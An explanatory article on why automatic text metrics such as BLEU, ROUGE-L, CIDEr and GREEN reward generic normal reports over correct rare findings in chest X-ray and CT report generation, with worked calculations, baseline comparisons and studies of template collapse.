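# Text evaluation metrics that reward normal-sounding answers over correct rare findings

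## How generated text is scored against a reference, and why the usual answer scores well

An automatic text evaluation metric is a formula that scores text written by a computer program. Most of these metrics measure how closely the program's text, called the *candidate*, resembles a *reference*, which is text that people wrote for the same task. Developers of systems for translation, summarization, image captioning, dialogue and medical reporting use these scores to compare systems, and often to decide which version of a system to keep.

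Scoring generated text against a reference began as a way to save labour in machine translation. Human evaluations could take months, and nobody could reuse the work for the next version of a system. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002), written at IBM, proposed a score that developers could compute after every day's changes, based on how close the output was to a professional translation. This works tolerably when each source sentence calls for its own translation, but much less well when most of the references say nearly the same thing, because a program can then resemble most of them while ignoring its input. If the cases that matter are also the unusual ones, such a program misses them and still scores well.

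Many of the best-documented examples come from radiology, where programs write reports on medical images.

### What a chest X-ray report contains

A radiologist who reads a chest X-ray writes a short report for the doctor who ordered it. The *findings* section describes what the image shows, and the *impression* section sums it up, often in one sentence. The report may also include a line on why the doctor ordered the examination and another on earlier images. Each statement about what the examination shows, normal or abnormal, is also called a finding.

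Most statements in a chest X-ray report describe normal findings, even for sick patients. *Encoder-decoder models for chest X-ray report generation perform no better than unconditioned…* (Babar, van Laarhoven and Marchiori, 2021) lists the topics a report covers: the size and outline of the heart, the condition of the lungs, lung problems caused by the heart, and fractures. Radiologists rarely leave out a topic, and a patient rarely has abnormalities under all of them, so a patient with a broken rib gets one abnormal sentence among several normal ones. Radiologists also write *pertinent negatives*, statements that something clinically relevant is absent, such as "no pneumothorax" (no air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), because the referring doctor needs to know that they looked.

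IU X-ray, the Indiana University collection, has 7,470 images and 3,955 reports. About 76% of the sentences in its reports describe no abnormality, according to Pino, Parra and colleagues (2020) in *Inspecting state of the art performance and NLP metrics in image-based medical…*. MIMIC-CXR is far larger, with 377,110 images from 227,835 examinations at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, according to PhysioNet, which distributes it. CT-RATE pairs reports with three-dimensional chest CT scans. In all of these collections, an examination normally has a single report, so generated text is scored against one reference.

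### Counting shared words: BLEU and ROUGE-L

BLEU and ROUGE are *overlap metrics*, which score a candidate text by the words and word sequences it shares with the reference. An *n-gram* is a run of *n* consecutive tokens, which are words and, in many programs, punctuation marks.

BLEU starts from precision, the fraction of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Plain precision is easy to fool. Papineni and colleagues give the candidate "the the the the the the the", every word of which occurs in the reference "The cat is on the mat." They therefore clip the count: a word earns credit only as many times as it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs twice there, so the precision falls from 7/7 to 2/7. For n-grams of length *n*, over a whole test set,

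$$p_n = \frac{\text{clipped n-gram matches}}{\text{all n-grams in the candidates}}.$$

A very short candidate could still get a perfect precision by containing only safe words. To prevent this, BLEU includes a brevity penalty. With *c* for the total length of the candidates and *r* for that of the references,

$$BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases} \qquad \text{BLEU-}N = BP \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p_n\right).$$

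The second formula multiplies the penalty by the geometric mean of the precisions. BLEU-1 uses only single words, and BLEU-4, the usual choice, uses runs of one to four words.

ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004 for judging summaries, is a family of scores. The one most common in radiology, ROUGE-L, rests on the longest common subsequence (LCS): the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with or without other words between them. Dividing its length by the length of the candidate gives a precision *P*, and dividing by the length of the reference gives a recall *R*. The score combines them:

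$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{R+\beta^2 P}.$$

A β above 1 gives recall more weight. Babar and colleagues give 1.2 as the typical setting.

Both metrics are old, but studies of report generators still use them. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 such studies published up to 2024, at least ten of which report a BLEU score.

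### One wrong report, scored by hand

Pino and colleagues show an extract from a radiologist's report in IU X-ray beside a *constant report*, a fixed text that a program could output for every patient. The patient has an enlarged heart and over-inflated lungs that have flattened both halves of the diaphragm. The constant report describes the heart and lungs as normal. The last column below is an invented paraphrase that gets every fact right in different words ("cardiomegaly" means an enlarged heart).

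| Topic | Radiologist's report (reference) | Constant report | Correct paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | The cardiac silhouette is enlarged. | The cardiac silhouette is normal in size and configuration. | Cardiomegaly. |
| Lungs | The lungs are hyperexpanded with flattening of the bilateral hemidiaphragms. | The lungs are clear. | Overinflated lungs with flat diaphragms bilaterally. |
| Space around the lungs | No pneumothorax or pleural effusion. | No pneumothorax or pleural effusion. | No pleural fluid or pneumothorax. |

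Count each full stop as a token and ignore capitals. The reference then has 23 tokens, the constant report 21 and the paraphrase 15. The brevity penalty for the constant report is $e^{1-23/21} = 0.909$, and for the much terser paraphrase it is 0.587. The n-gram matches and the resulting scores are:

| Length of n-gram | Constant report: matches | Constant report: BLEU-n | Paraphrase: matches | Paraphrase: BLEU-n |
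|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15/21 | 0.65 | 9/15 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 12/20 | 0.60 | 1/14 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 9/19 | 0.53 | 0/13 | 0 |
| 4 | 6/18 | 0.46 | 0/12 | 0 |
| Average of the four | | 0.56 | | 0.12 |

The constant report's average of 0.56 matches the figure in Pino and colleagues. The calculation also reproduces their ROUGE-L of 0.676, because the longest common subsequence has 15 tokens, which makes *P* 15/21 and *R* 15/23. The paraphrase shares a subsequence of only seven tokens, three of them full stops, so its ROUGE-L is about 0.355. (The paraphrase and its scores were worked out for this report and do not come from Pino and colleagues.) A developer who compared the programs by these scores alone would keep the one that missed the enlarged heart.

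Of the 15 matching tokens, six come from the last sentence, which is correct. The other nine don't state any findings: "the cardiac silhouette is", "the lungs are" and two full stops. The words that carry the diagnosis, such as "enlarged" and "hyperexpanded", are a small part of the reference, so getting them wrong lowers the score only slightly.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages the paraphrase. The paraphrase is short, and unsmoothed BLEU-4 falls to zero if no n-grams of even one length match the reference. Papineni and colleagues knew this and expected it to be very rare on a test set of reasonable size. But even without a brevity penalty, the paraphrase would have a single-word precision of 0.60, against 0.71 for the wrong report.

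Papineni and colleagues defended BLEU more generally, as a metric that only had to agree with human judgment when averaged over a test set. They expected accidents of phrasing to cancel out, since every system is scored against the same references and the translators differ in style. That is reasonable for phrasing, but errors like the one about the enlarged heart don't cancel out. When a test set is made up mostly of normal statements, the stock normal wording scores a little higher on nearly every patient and a little lower on a few.

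Overlap metrics penalise both missed and false findings only lightly. Babar and colleagues point out that a report can differ from its reference by one negation, mean the opposite and still get a very good BLEU score. Deleting "No" from the radiologist's last sentence above turns an all-clear into a report of trapped air or fluid, yet BLEU-4 is still 0.88 and ROUGE-L 0.97. These light penalties therefore favour normal reports only when most of the references are normal.

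### Weighting rare words, and comparing meanings

CIDEr looks like a direct remedy, since it gives less weight to common phrases. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, designed it for captions of photographs. The weight of n-gram *k* in a text *s* is

$$g_k(s) = \frac{h_k(s)}{\sum_l h_l(s)}\;\log\frac{|I|}{|I_k|},$$

where $h_k(s)$ is the number of times the n-gram occurs in the text, $|I|$ is the number of images in the test set and $|I_k|$ is the number of images with that n-gram in at least one reference. In a test set of 1,000 images, a phrase found in the references of all 1,000 has a logarithm of zero and drops out. For a phrase found with 800 the logarithm is 0.22, and for one found with ten it is 4.6. The weights for all n-grams of length *n* form a vector $g^n$, and the score is the average cosine similarity between the candidate *c* and the *m* references $s_1, \dots,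 s_m$:

$$\text{CIDEr}_n = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{g^n(c)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\|g^n(c)\|\,\|g^n(s_j)\|}.$$

The final figure is the mean over lengths one to four.

Weighting by rarity takes most of the credit away from "no pneumothorax or pleural effusion", but rarity is only a rough stand-in for importance. An odd turn of phrase that is as rare as a dangerous finding gets the same weight. And because radiologists write "no pneumothorax" so often, the word "pneumothorax" is common and gets a low weight, even in the report of a patient who has one. Only longer phrases such as "large pneumothorax" separate a positive finding from a negative one, and the candidate gets credit for them only if it matches the radiologist's exact wording.

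Vedantam and colleagues also measured something other than correctness, namely how close a caption comes to the way most people would describe the picture. They distinguished this from what people prefer, noting that "what humans like often does not correspond to what is human-like". They found that five descriptions per image were too few, so they collected 50. The approach does not transfer well to radiology with one report per examination, because there is no group of describers to form a consensus about a particular patient, and most radiologists would describe most patients as normal.

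CIDEr-D is a variant of CIDEr designed to resist gaming. Vedantam and colleagues found that repeating confident words in a long sentence could raise the CIDEr score, so they clipped the counts, stopped reducing words to their stems and added a penalty, $e^{-d^2/72}$, for a difference in length *d* between candidate and reference. Their captions averaged about ten words. A difference of 12 words, which is trivial in a radiology report, cuts the score by 86%, so a low CIDEr-D may reflect length more than content. Babar and colleagues note that many programs compute CIDEr-D but call it CIDEr, so it is often unclear which one a paper used.

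BERTScore addresses the other weakness, the failure to recognize paraphrases. It is a *similarity metric*, which uses a language model to estimate closeness of meaning. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the reference "people like foreign cars", for which BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars". The metric runs the reference and the candidate through a model such as BERT, which turns each token into a vector that depends on the surrounding words. It then matches each reference token with the most similar candidate token and averages the similarities to get recall. Matching in the other direction gives precision, and the score is the harmonic mean of the two. Across translation and captioning systems, BERTScore agreed with human judgments better than existing metrics did.

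BERTScore would presumably score the cardiomegaly paraphrase higher than BLEU does, but it still averages over tokens. If one reference token out of 23 has no close match, recall drops by at most a few hundredths, whether the token is "the" or "enlarged". The drop may be even smaller when "normal" replaces "enlarged", because models that learn by guessing missing words tend to give similar vectors to words that fit the same gap. Zhang and colleagues offer an optional weighting by rarity, which has the same benefits and drawbacks as CIDEr's.

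### Counting findings right and wrong

Doctors judge a test by a different set of numbers, which ignore wording altogether. Take one abnormality and sort the patients into four groups: true positives (TP), who have it and whose report includes it; false negatives (FN), who have it and whose report omits it; false positives (FP), whose report includes it wrongly; and true negatives (TN). Then

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{TN}{TN+FP}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}.$$

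Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of affected patients that the system catches. Specificity is the share of unaffected patients that it correctly clears. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

and true negatives do not enter into it, so a system cannot raise its F1 by clearing large numbers of healthy people.

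F1 can be averaged across several abnormalities in two ways. *Macro* averaging computes F1 for each abnormality and takes the plain mean. *Micro* averaging pools all the counts and computes one F1. The choice matters a good deal when *prevalence*, the share of cases in which an abnormality is present, varies. Suppose that among 1,000 patients, 200 have an enlarged heart and 20 have a pneumothorax. A system catches 160 of the enlarged hearts with 40 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.80. It catches two of the pneumothoraces with two false alarms, for an F1 of 0.17. The macro average is 0.48, but the micro average is 0.76 because the pneumothoraces contribute little to the pooled counts. Specificity for pneumothorax is 99.8%, even though the system missed 18 of the 20 patients who had one.

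Published F1 scores are not always labeled as micro or macro. In the table that Tran and colleagues compiled, one system's score is labeled micro F1 and another system has both kinds, but several have only "F1-14", an F1 over 14 labels. These scores depend on a *label extractor*, a program that reads a report and marks each abnormality on a fixed list as present or absent.

### When it pays to report an abnormality

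The pull towards the normal answer does not depend on n-grams, and it would remain if a metric understood every sentence perfectly. Imagine a metric that gives one point for each statement that agrees with the reference and nothing otherwise. A system has looked at an image and puts the probability of some abnormality at *p*. If it reports the abnormality, it can expect *p* points. If it reports that there is none, it can expect 1 − *p*. The abnormal statement is the better bet only when

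$$p > 1-p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Medicine seldom works with that threshold, because the two possible errors do different amounts of harm. Let $c_m$ be the cost of a miss and $c_f$ the cost of a false alarm. Reporting the abnormality has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_f$, and leaving it out has an expected cost of $p\,c_m$. Reporting is the cheaper course when

$$(1-p)\,c_f < p\,c_m, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{c_f}{c_f+c_m}.$$

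Suppose the chance of a pneumothorax on an image is 30%. If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, a pneumothorax should be reported only when its probability is above 1/2, so the best report here is "no pneumothorax". If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1/11, about 9%, and the best report is that there is a pneumothorax. For 100 such patients, writing "no pneumothorax" every time leads to 30 misses, which are as harmful as 300 false alarms. Reporting a pneumothorax every time leads to 70 false alarms. The one-point metric still ranks "no pneumothorax" first, by 70 points to 30.

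The two rules differ only when *p* is between 9% and 50%. A system that can tell from the image with near certainty whether a pneumothorax is present will do well under either rule, so the fault in the metric does most harm where images are hard to read or the system reads them badly. If a system does not use the image at all, its best estimate of *p* is the prevalence, which is under 50% for nearly every abnormality. It therefore scores best by calling everything normal for every patient.

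The effect grows when a report covers many findings. Suppose a patient may have any of ten abnormalities, each independently with a probability of 30%. The one-point metric favours a report that calls all ten normal. The chance that all ten statements are right is $0.7^{10}$, less than 3%, so the best-scoring report almost certainly misses at least one abnormality.

Real overlap metrics are probably worse than this idealized one, because normal findings, unlike abnormal ones, have stock wordings. If a correct normal statement earns the full point but a correct abnormal statement earns half because its wording differs from the radiologist's, reporting the abnormality scores higher on average only when $p/2 > 1-p$, which raises the threshold to 2/3. A wrong normal sentence also earns partial credit for the words it shares with the reference, as in the enlarged-heart example, and this raises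 the threshold further.

The usual ways of training and running a report generator also favor normal sentences. The generator writes one word at a time, based on the image and the words so far. In training, developers adjust it to give a higher probability to each next word in radiologists' reports. Every word counts equally, so when three quarters of the sentences describe normal findings, most of the adjustment comes from those sentences, and rare findings supply few examples.

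In principle, training of this kind preserves the rare finding. With unlimited data the model would learn the true probabilities. If 30% of images like this one came with a report of pneumothorax, texts that report it would have a combined probability of 30%. The finding is lost at the next step, decoding, when the program has to settle on one text, commonly by looking for the most probable one. With 30% against 70%, the chosen text never reports the pneumothorax, just as under the one-point metric. Varied wording makes this worse here too. If a pneumothorax has a probability of 60%, split evenly over four phrasings, each phrasing has 15%, and the program chooses the stock sentence that denies it, which has 40%.

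Babar and colleagues trained two report generators to predict the next word and concluded that standardized reports push such models towards descriptions that fit both normal and abnormal patients. Their experiments do not separate the effects of training from those of decoding.

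## Chest X-ray reports written without looking at the image

If the usual metrics favour the normal answer as strongly as the arithmetic suggests, a program without access to the X-ray should score about as well as one that has it. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups tested this by comparing *encoder-decoder* systems, which most report generators were at the time, with *baselines*, simple methods built only for comparison. In an encoder-decoder system, one neural network, the encoder, turns the image into numbers, and another, the decoder, writes the report from them. If a trained system doesn't score higher than a baseline that ignores the image, its score is no evidence that it gets useful information from the image.

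### One normal report for everyone

Pino and colleagues compared five weak baselines with published systems on IU X-ray. One of them, the nearest-neighbour baseline, does use the image. It finds the most similar training image and copies its report. The constant report uses no information about the patient. Every patient in the test set gets the same text, which is the one that missed the enlarged heart in the earlier example.

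The constant report scored 0.289 on BLEU, averaged over BLEU-1 to BLEU-4, and 0.357 on ROUGE-L. The trained system from *Clinically Accurate Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) scored 0.225 and 0.359. The best system in the comparison scored 0.310 and 0.380, about 0.02 higher than the constant report on each metric.

Comparing extracted labels instead of words did not obviously help. The constant report's label accuracy, the share of abnormality labels on which it agreed with the radiologist's report, was 0.915. This is high because most patients lack most abnormalities, and each one that a report correctly leaves out counts as agreement. On the same collection, Liu and colleagues found that marking every label negative gives an accuracy of 0.911.

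The area under the ROC curve does expose the constant report. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate, and the area under it is the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen patient with the abnormality a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting a tie as half. A program that treats every patient alike ties every time, so its area is 0.500 however rare the abnormality is, which is the value Pino and colleagues measured.

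The constant report also scores very low on F1. *Clinically Correct Report Generation from Chest X-rays using Templates* (Pino, Parra and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by the same group, reports a macro F1 of 0.038 for it on IU X-ray and 0.021 on MIMIC-CXR. Its macro recall is 0.071, or 1/14, on both datasets. The label extractor has 14 labels, including "No Finding". Because the constant report calls every patient healthy, it evidently gets a recall of 1 on that label and 0 on the other 13.

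Trained systems can also end up ignoring the image without anyone intending it. Harzig, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Data Bias Problems for Chest X-ray Image Report Generation*, tracked BLEU-4 while they trained several generators on IU X-ray. One generator reached its highest score when it was writing the same paragraph for every image in the validation set, the cases set aside for choosing between versions. Developers usually keep the version with the highest validation score, which here would have been the one that wrote identical reports. Harzig and colleagues instead used BLEU-4 to choose only among versions that produced at least four different opening sentences across the validation set.

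### Searching for the best single report

Pino and colleagues' constant report wasn't tuned to any metric, so it may understate how well a fixed text can do. Babar and colleagues went looking for the best one. For a metric *s* and a set *R* of training reports, they wanted

$$c^*(s,R)=\arg\max_{c\,\in\,C}\; s(c,R),$$

the text *c* that scores highest when every patient in the training set gets it. The number of possible texts in *C* grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can try them all.

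They used two shortcuts. The first was to consider only reports that radiologists had already written. They scored each training report as if it were the answer for every patient and kept the one with the highest score. With about 2,500 training reports, this takes some six million comparisons, but for BLEU, CIDEr-D and label accuracy, a program can count the n-grams or labels once and score each report from the resulting table. Each of these metrics has a different highest-scoring report. The second shortcut was to build a text from scratch. They collected the most frequent words, with repeats, until there were as many as in an average report, then joined them using the most frequent word pairs. The resulting text is ungrammatical and meaningless.

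Babar and colleagues used training data to choose the fixed texts, then scored them on 250 held-out IU X-ray records, averaging over five random splits. They trained three encoder-decoder systems on the same splits. SA&T ("Show, Attend and Tell") is a captioning method that focuses on different parts of the image as it writes, MRA writes a report sentence by sentence, and CDGPT2 is built on the language model GPT-2.

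| Source of the report | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | CIDEr-D | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA&T | 0.358 | 0.105 | 0.298 | 0.330 | 0.870 |
| MRA | 0.322 | 0.094 | 0.280 | 0.080 | 0.874 |
| CDGPT2 | 0.364 | 0.107 | 0.311 | 0.324 | 0.863 |
| Fixed report chosen for BLEU-4 | 0.437 | 0.130 | 0.277 | 0.267 | 0.910 |
| Fixed report chosen for CIDEr-D | 0.425 | 0.116 | 0.273 | 0.321 | 0.868 |
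| Fixed report chosen for label accuracy | 0.331 | 0.067 | 0.231 | 0.090 | 0.910 |
| Frequent words strung together | 0.508 | 0.115 | 0.276 | 0.260 | 0.743 |

The string of frequent words scored higher than all three trained systems on BLEU-4, a metric that is supposed to reward fluent four-word sequences. On ROUGE-L, two of the trained systems, SA&T and CDGPT2, scored significantly higher than any fixed text.

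Babar and colleagues chose the fixed report for BLEU-4 by its wording alone, but it also has a label accuracy of 0.910. The most typical wording mostly describes a normal X-ray, and a report like that gets most labels right. These figures are for the findings and impression sections together. On the findings section alone, SA&T scored 0.877 and the best fixed report scored 0.913.

The trained systems may do better on sick patients, with the healthy majority hiding this advantage. Babar and colleagues split the test patients by IU X-ray's diagnostic tags, which mark some examinations as normal.

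| Source of the report | BLEU-4, normal | BLEU-4, abnormal | Label accuracy, normal | Label accuracy, abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA&T | 0.120 | 0.062 | 0.893 | 0.855 |
| MRA | 0.107 | 0.080 | 0.912 | 0.853 |
| CDGPT2 | 0.103 | 0.109 | 0.863 | 0.862 |
| Fixed report chosen for BLEU-4 | 0.132 | 0.112 | 0.924 | 0.905 |

The fixed report also has higher label accuracy than the trained system on the abnormal patients, 0.905 against 0.855. With 14 labels, that means about 1.3 wrong labels per patient against about two. A trained system that names the wrong abnormality makes two errors, a miss and a false alarm, while a normal report makes only the miss. Scoring normal and abnormal patients separately therefore doesn't fix the problem with label accuracy. One would have to measure sensitivity for each label, as in the pneumothorax example of the previous section.

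### Giving each patient someone else's report

A fixed report differs from a trained system's output in length and style, and it mentions the same abnormalities, if any, for every patient. The *permutation test* of Babar and colleagues removes these differences. They had a trained system write a report for every test image, shuffled the reports so that patients got reports written for others, and computed the metrics again. Shuffling keeps the same set of texts and breaks only the link between report and image, so the scores should fall if the system had been using the image.

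| System | BLEU-4 before | BLEU-4 after | CIDEr-D before | CIDEr-D after | Label accuracy before | Label accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA&T | 0.105 | 0.088 | 0.330 | 0.290 | 0.870 | 0.862 |
| MRA | 0.094 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.067 | 0.874 | 0.875 |
| CDGPT2 | 0.107 | 0.092 | 0.324 | 0.221 | 0.863 | 0.854 |

Label accuracy hardly changed after shuffling. Shuffling can lower it substantially, even though two mostly normal reports share most of their labels. Suppose an abnormality is present in 8% of patients, and a perfect system reports it in exactly those patients. After shuffling, report and patient agree with probability $0.08^2 + 0.92^2 \approx 0.85$, so accuracy drops from 1.00 to 0.85. SA&T's accuracy before shuffling was 0.870, already close to that of the perfect system after shuffling.

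The only statistically significant before-and-after difference was in CDGPT2's ROUGE score. Babar and colleagues concluded that these systems make no effective use of the image, which is slightly too strong. With 250 test patients, the significance test could easily have missed a small effect, and BLEU-4 and CIDEr-D fell for all three systems, with CDGPT2 losing almost a third of its CIDEr-D. The systems may have used the image a little, but not enough to change which abnormalities they reported correctly, at least as measured by label accuracy.

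### Would a better overlap metric be enough?

One reply is that BLEU and ROUGE are simply bad metrics, and that CIDEr, which gives extra weight to rare phrases, already solves the problem. Pino and colleagues' benchmark seems to support this. The constant report has a CIDEr-D of only 0.293, compared with 1.490 for Liu and colleagues' system and 1.334 for an earlier system, TieNet.

The gap is partly due to comparing numbers from different papers. Liu and colleagues had also trained a language model on the reports alone, with no images, and scored it with the same code and data as their main system. It got 0.747, which makes the trained system's advantage about twofold under the same conditions, compared with an apparent fivefold advantage in the benchmark. Babar and colleagues retrained SA&T and got a CIDEr-D of 0.396, whereas Liu and colleagues had published 1.276. The other metrics agreed,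 and Babar and colleagues could not explain the difference in CIDEr-D. CIDEr-D also doesn't separate every trained system from the constant report. KERP, which combines retrieved templates with generated text, scored 0.280, slightly below the constant report.

The systems with higher CIDEr scores did not have consistently higher label accuracy. Liu and colleagues' system had an accuracy of 0.916 and TieNet 0.902, while their image-blind language model had 0.914 and the constant report 0.915. This is weaker evidence against CIDEr than it looks, because all four accuracies are close to the 0.911 obtained by marking every finding absent. Such small differences can't show whether two systems are equally good at finding disease or one is better.

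The follow-up by Pino and colleagues is a cleaner test. They built a system in which a classifier checks the image for 13 abnormalities and a program inserts one of two prewritten sentences for each, depending on whether the classifier found it. They then ran the system with two sets of sentences that report the same findings in different words. The "single" set has a separate short sentence for every abnormality. The "grouped" set uses phrases that radiologists prefer, so the report for a patient with no lung abnormality says "The lungs are clear" instead of ruling out each abnormality in its own sentence.

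| IU X-ray | BLEU (average) | CIDEr-D | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant report | 0.297 | 0.307 | 0.038 |
| Template system, single sentences | 0.167 | 0.030 | 0.239 |
| Template system, grouped sentences | 0.273 | 0.249 | 0.239 |

Rewording the negative findings multiplied CIDEr-D by eight without changing any diagnosis, and the constant report still scored higher than a system with six times its F1. The single sentences probably scored low partly because CIDEr-D penalizes length, and a list of 13 sentences is longer than most reports. That penalty doesn't depend on whether the findings are correct.

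CIDEr discounts common phrases but can still favour a constant report, and the sentence counts of Harzig and colleagues suggest why. Radiologists have several stock ways to call a patient normal, so none is common enough for CIDEr to reduce its weight to zero. The most frequent sentence in IU X-ray, "no acute cardiopulmonary abnormality", occurs 947 times in 3,955 reports. If each occurrence is in a different report, the sentence appears in about one report in four, and its rarity weight is log(3955/947), or about 1.4. "The lungs are clear" occurs 698 times, and "lungs are clear" another 451. Of the 8,022 distinct sentences, 6,290 occur fewer than three times, so a generator has little chance of matching one of these and earning its large weight.

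*Baselines for Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (Boag, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) compared several methods on MIMIC-CXR, including random retrieval of reports and *n-gram language models*, which choose each word based on the few words before it. Here too, BLEU and CIDEr gave higher scores to random but grammatical clinical sentences than to the n-gram text, although the n-gram text was more clinically accurate. The most sophisticated models, however, did best on both the text metrics and clinical accuracy.

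Lovelace and Mortazavi (2020) found the same mixed result in *Learning to Generate Clinically Coherent Chest X-Ray Reports*. On a scale of 0 to 100, SA&T had a CIDEr of 27.8, compared with 12.5 for copying the nearest neighbour's report, but the copied reports had about twice the macro F1, at 20.6 against 10.1. The paper's own system, built on the newer transformer architecture, beat both methods on CIDEr and F1. So an overlap metric can still pick out a system that is better on both metrics, but it misleads when one system writes more like a radiologist and another finds more disease. A developer who has only the overlap score can't tell which of these cases applies.

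### How later systems compare

The constant report's score depends only on the metric and the references, so it doesn't change as new generators appear, and their scores have to be compared with it. The results for the trained systems depend much more on the data and computing power available at the time. Babar and colleagues trained theirs on about 2,500 records and lacked the computing power to train on MIMIC-CXR. Many current generators have been trained on hundreds of thousands of X-rays, and some on more than a million.

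*Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction* (Seibold, Jaus and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with current systems. On MIMIC-CXR, giving the same normal report for every X-ray gets a macro F1 of 0.008, while the ten published systems tested range from 0.18 to 0.39. On GREEN, a newer metric in which a language model counts clinically significant errors, that report gets 0.16 and most of the ten systems score between 0.27 and 0.32.

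On IU X-ray, however, GREEN still favors the most common report, even though it uses a language model's judgment instead of n-grams. Giving every patient that report yields a GREEN score of 0.649, which ties with the highest-scoring trained system, Google's MedGemma, even though the common report's macro F1 is 0.040 and MedGemma's is 0.190. Another system, CheXagent-2, has a higher F1 of 0.277 but a GREEN score of only 0.407. The results probably differ between the collections because disease is rarer in IU X-ray. Liu and colleagues found that 16.7% of the disease labels in MIMIC-CXR are positive, against 5.4% in IU X-ray, so a normal report is much more often nearly right in IU X-ray.

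*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) also describes a recent test similar to the permutation test. The researchers asked models yes-or-no questions about X-rays, then swapped in another patient's image. Random shuffling mostly pairs patients who have the same label for any given finding, which weakens the test. They therefore made separate swaps, one with an image that had the same label for the finding in question and one with an image that had the opposite label. A system that reads images perfectly would change none of its correct answers after the same-label swap and all of them after the opposite-label swap.

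Five models received both image and question. Three of them changed 22% to 26% of their correct answers when the image was swapped for one with the same label, and 48% to 54% when the new image had the opposite label. These three use the image, but they kept about half of their originally correct answers even when the correct answer had reversed. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed about 14% after one kind of swap and 15% after the other, so its answers did not follow the finding. LLaVA-Med-7B always answered "yes". Question answering is easier to test than report writing, and a model may behave differently in the two tasks.

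*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) counted the clinically significant errors in whole reports from ten chest X-ray models and 13 CT models, and compared them with the errors in a template report of normal findings that ignores the image. Several of the X-ray models made fewer errors than the template, but most of the CT models made more.

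## CT and X-ray report generators that repeat one normal report

The encoder-decoder systems that scored no better than a constant report were small, and most had little training data. Many developers have since moved to *vision-language models*, which connect an image encoder to a large language model that already writes fluently. Some of these newer systems still give most patients one of a few generic reports. Researchers call this *template collapse*, and two studies from 2026 measured it, one on chest CT and one on chest X-rays.

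### Counting repeated reports

*Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four existing report generators on CT-RATE. CT-CHAT is a chat model for chest CT. SAMF combines features of single slices with features of the whole scan, Reg2Rg ties its findings to regions of the body, and HULU-Med is a general medical model.

CT-CHAT gave 452 of 1,564 scans (28.9%) exactly the same report, which describes a normal chest. SAMF gave one normal report to 325 scans (20.8%). It wrote about 19 different reports, and six of them covered 80% of the scans. The most common report written by a radiologist appears 13 times (0.8%).

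Exact copies are easy to count, but a generator can avoid them by putting the same stock sentences in a different order. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues therefore also computed an *effective vocabulary*. If *p(w)* is the share of all n-word sequences in the output that are the sequence *w*, then

$$H_n=-\sum_w p(w)\log_2 p(w), \qquad \text{effV}_n = 2^{H_n}.$$

$H_n$ is the entropy of the sequences. When a set of reports uses 1,000 two-word sequences equally often, the effective vocabulary is 1,000. If 100 of those sequences make up half of the text and the other 900 share the rest evenly, the effective vocabulary falls to 600. Distinct-n, an older measure from dialogue research, would be the same in both cases because it counts each sequence once, however often it occurs.

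Another measure, *normal bias similarity*, compares reports by meaning. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues used a language model to turn each report into a vector. They averaged the vectors of radiologists' reports on scans with no listed abnormality, then took the cosine similarity between that average and each generated report's vector. A high value means the generated report reads like a description of a healthy patient.

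| Source of the reports | Share of reports that differ | Share taken by the most frequent report | Effective two-word vocabulary | Similarity to normal reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 96.9% | 0.8% | 2,402 | not given |
| CT-CHAT | 20.1% | 28.9% | 392 | 0.877 |
| SAMF | 1.2% | 20.8% | 271 | 0.918 |
| Reg2Rg | 95.3% | 0.3% | 528 | 0.923 |
| HULU-Med | 99.2% | 0.7% | 1,393 | 0.845 |
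| CLarGen | 69.8% | 1.8% | 1,826 | 0.730 |

Maye-Lasserre and colleagues propose a system called CLarGen as a remedy. Reg2Rg hardly ever repeats a whole report, but its effective vocabulary is small and its reports are the most similar to normal ones, so it mostly rearranges normal statements. The similarity figures would be easier to interpret alongside a figure for the radiologists' own reports, which also consist largely of normal statements even when the patient is sick.

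### Which findings the reports omit

To see how template collapse harms patients, Maye-Lasserre and colleagues used *prevalence-stratified recall*. They ranked CT-RATE's 18 labeled abnormalities by prevalence and averaged recall separately over the rarest quarter and the most common quarter.

| System | ROUGE-L | Macro F1 | Precision | Recall, rarest quarter | Recall, commonest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
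| CT-CHAT | 0.382 | 0.189 | 0.493 | 0.035 | 0.207 |
| SAMF | 0.388 | 0.097 | 0.144 | 0.000 | 0.187 |
| Reg2Rg | 0.245 | 0.185 | 0.373 | 0.088 | 0.195 |
| HULU-Med | 0.340 | 0.194 | 0.303 | 0.058 | 0.300 |
| CLarGen | 0.298 | 0.486 | 0.405 | 0.628 | 0.622 |

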